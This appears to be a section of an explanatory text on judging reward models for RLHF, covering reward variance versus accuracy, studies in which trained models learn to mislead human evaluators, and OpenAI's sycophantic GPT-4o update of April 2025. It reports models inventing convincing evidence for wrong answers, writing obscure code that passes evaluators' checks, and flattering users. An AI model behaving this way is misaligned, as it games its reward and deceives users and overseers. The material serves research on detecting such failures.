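Pairwise accuracy may predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which pairwise accuracy ignores. If a good response scores only slightly higher than a bad one, the policy gets almost no signal to prefer it.

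Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this question in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

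Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model separates good essays from bad ones but gives all short answers similar scores. It will suit a policy that writes essays but be nearly useless for one that writes short answers. No single leaderboard can rank reward models for every policy.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a separate reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, and made a sixth that ranked responses perfectly but had artificially small gaps between its scores. The table shows four of the six, with scores adjusted to a common scale.

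| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect rankings, compressed gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The first model scored lowest on the public dataset, although it was the most accurate of the five trained models on the responses that the policy wrote. The model with perfect rankings improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy on either set of responses correlated negatively with it.

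The correlations were negative largely because the comparison included a reward model built to have perfect accuracy and small gaps. Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful. Averaging accuracy with variance predicted improvement better than variance alone did (0.94). High variance helps the policy learn quickly, but the policy may learn the wrong thing if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but did not produce the best policies, because the model was inaccurate.

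### When approval rises but correctness doesn't

Like reward models, human raters make errors, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and people had ten minutes to judge each program.

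| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

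People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. After training with the first reward model, evaluators judged answers to the reading questions less accurately than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the models had learned to write more consistent arguments for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence. The model trained to program wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried.

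The programming reward gave credit to any program that passed the two simplest available tests, rather than using a learned reward model. This rule was chosen because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The reward agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. Yet training against it raised approval without making the programs much better.

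Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that major bugs in the code had made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The paper does not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

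*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before training. But in conversations about products, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became substantially more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%, while unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead rose less.

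### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic, but OpenAI did not isolate its effect.

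Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

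The trial with users could not independently check a reward based on user approval. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter them, and they will probably like it in a trial too. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

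### Checking the reward model during training

A fixed test becomes less relevant as the policy changes, so developers can repeat the validation during training. They pause at intervals, sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have people label them, and compare the labels with the reward model's scores. If agreement has fallen, they stop training the policy or train a new reward model on the new labels.

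A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which responses are paired. In the example of invented statistics, suppose the reward model is still right on 95% of pairs in which both responses have the fault or neither does. When half of the policy's responses contain invented statistics, accuracy on random pairs of its responses falls to about 48%. When 96% contain them, accuracy rises back to about 87% because most pairs now have the fault on both sides, so a check late in training could miss the failure. Pairing new responses with ones from the initial policy would expose it, since people would prefer the old responses and the reward model would prefer the new ones.

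The scaling formula gives an estimate of how much retraining on fresh labels could help. If developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, four stages, each with a new reward model, would give about 2.4 times that gain. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model follows the same curve and that the distances add up. It must also fail at some point, since dividing the same distance into ever smaller stages can't improve a policy without limit. Even under these assumptions, each further improvement of the same size requires doubling the number of reward models.

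Each check takes time and money. A developer needs about 1,300 labelled pairs before a change and another 1,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 72% to 67%. This is affordable for everyday questions, since scoring both responses in 1,300 pairs would cost about £600 at PRISM's rate of 23 pence per score. Programs are far more expensive to judge. Wen and colleagues paid up to \$9 and allowed ten minutes for each judgment, so judging both programs in 1,300 pairs could cost \$23,400 and take 433 hours.

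Frick and colleagues tested reward models more directly by training a full policy with each one and having the public vote on the results, but this cost so much that they could include only nine. Developers can use cheap benchmarks to discard weak reward models and save human labels for checking the remaining ones on their own policy's responses.

New labels from the same raters can't reveal mistakes the raters share, so some of the budget has to go to slower checks on a smaller sample, such as running a full set of tests on each program or giving experts unlimited time.
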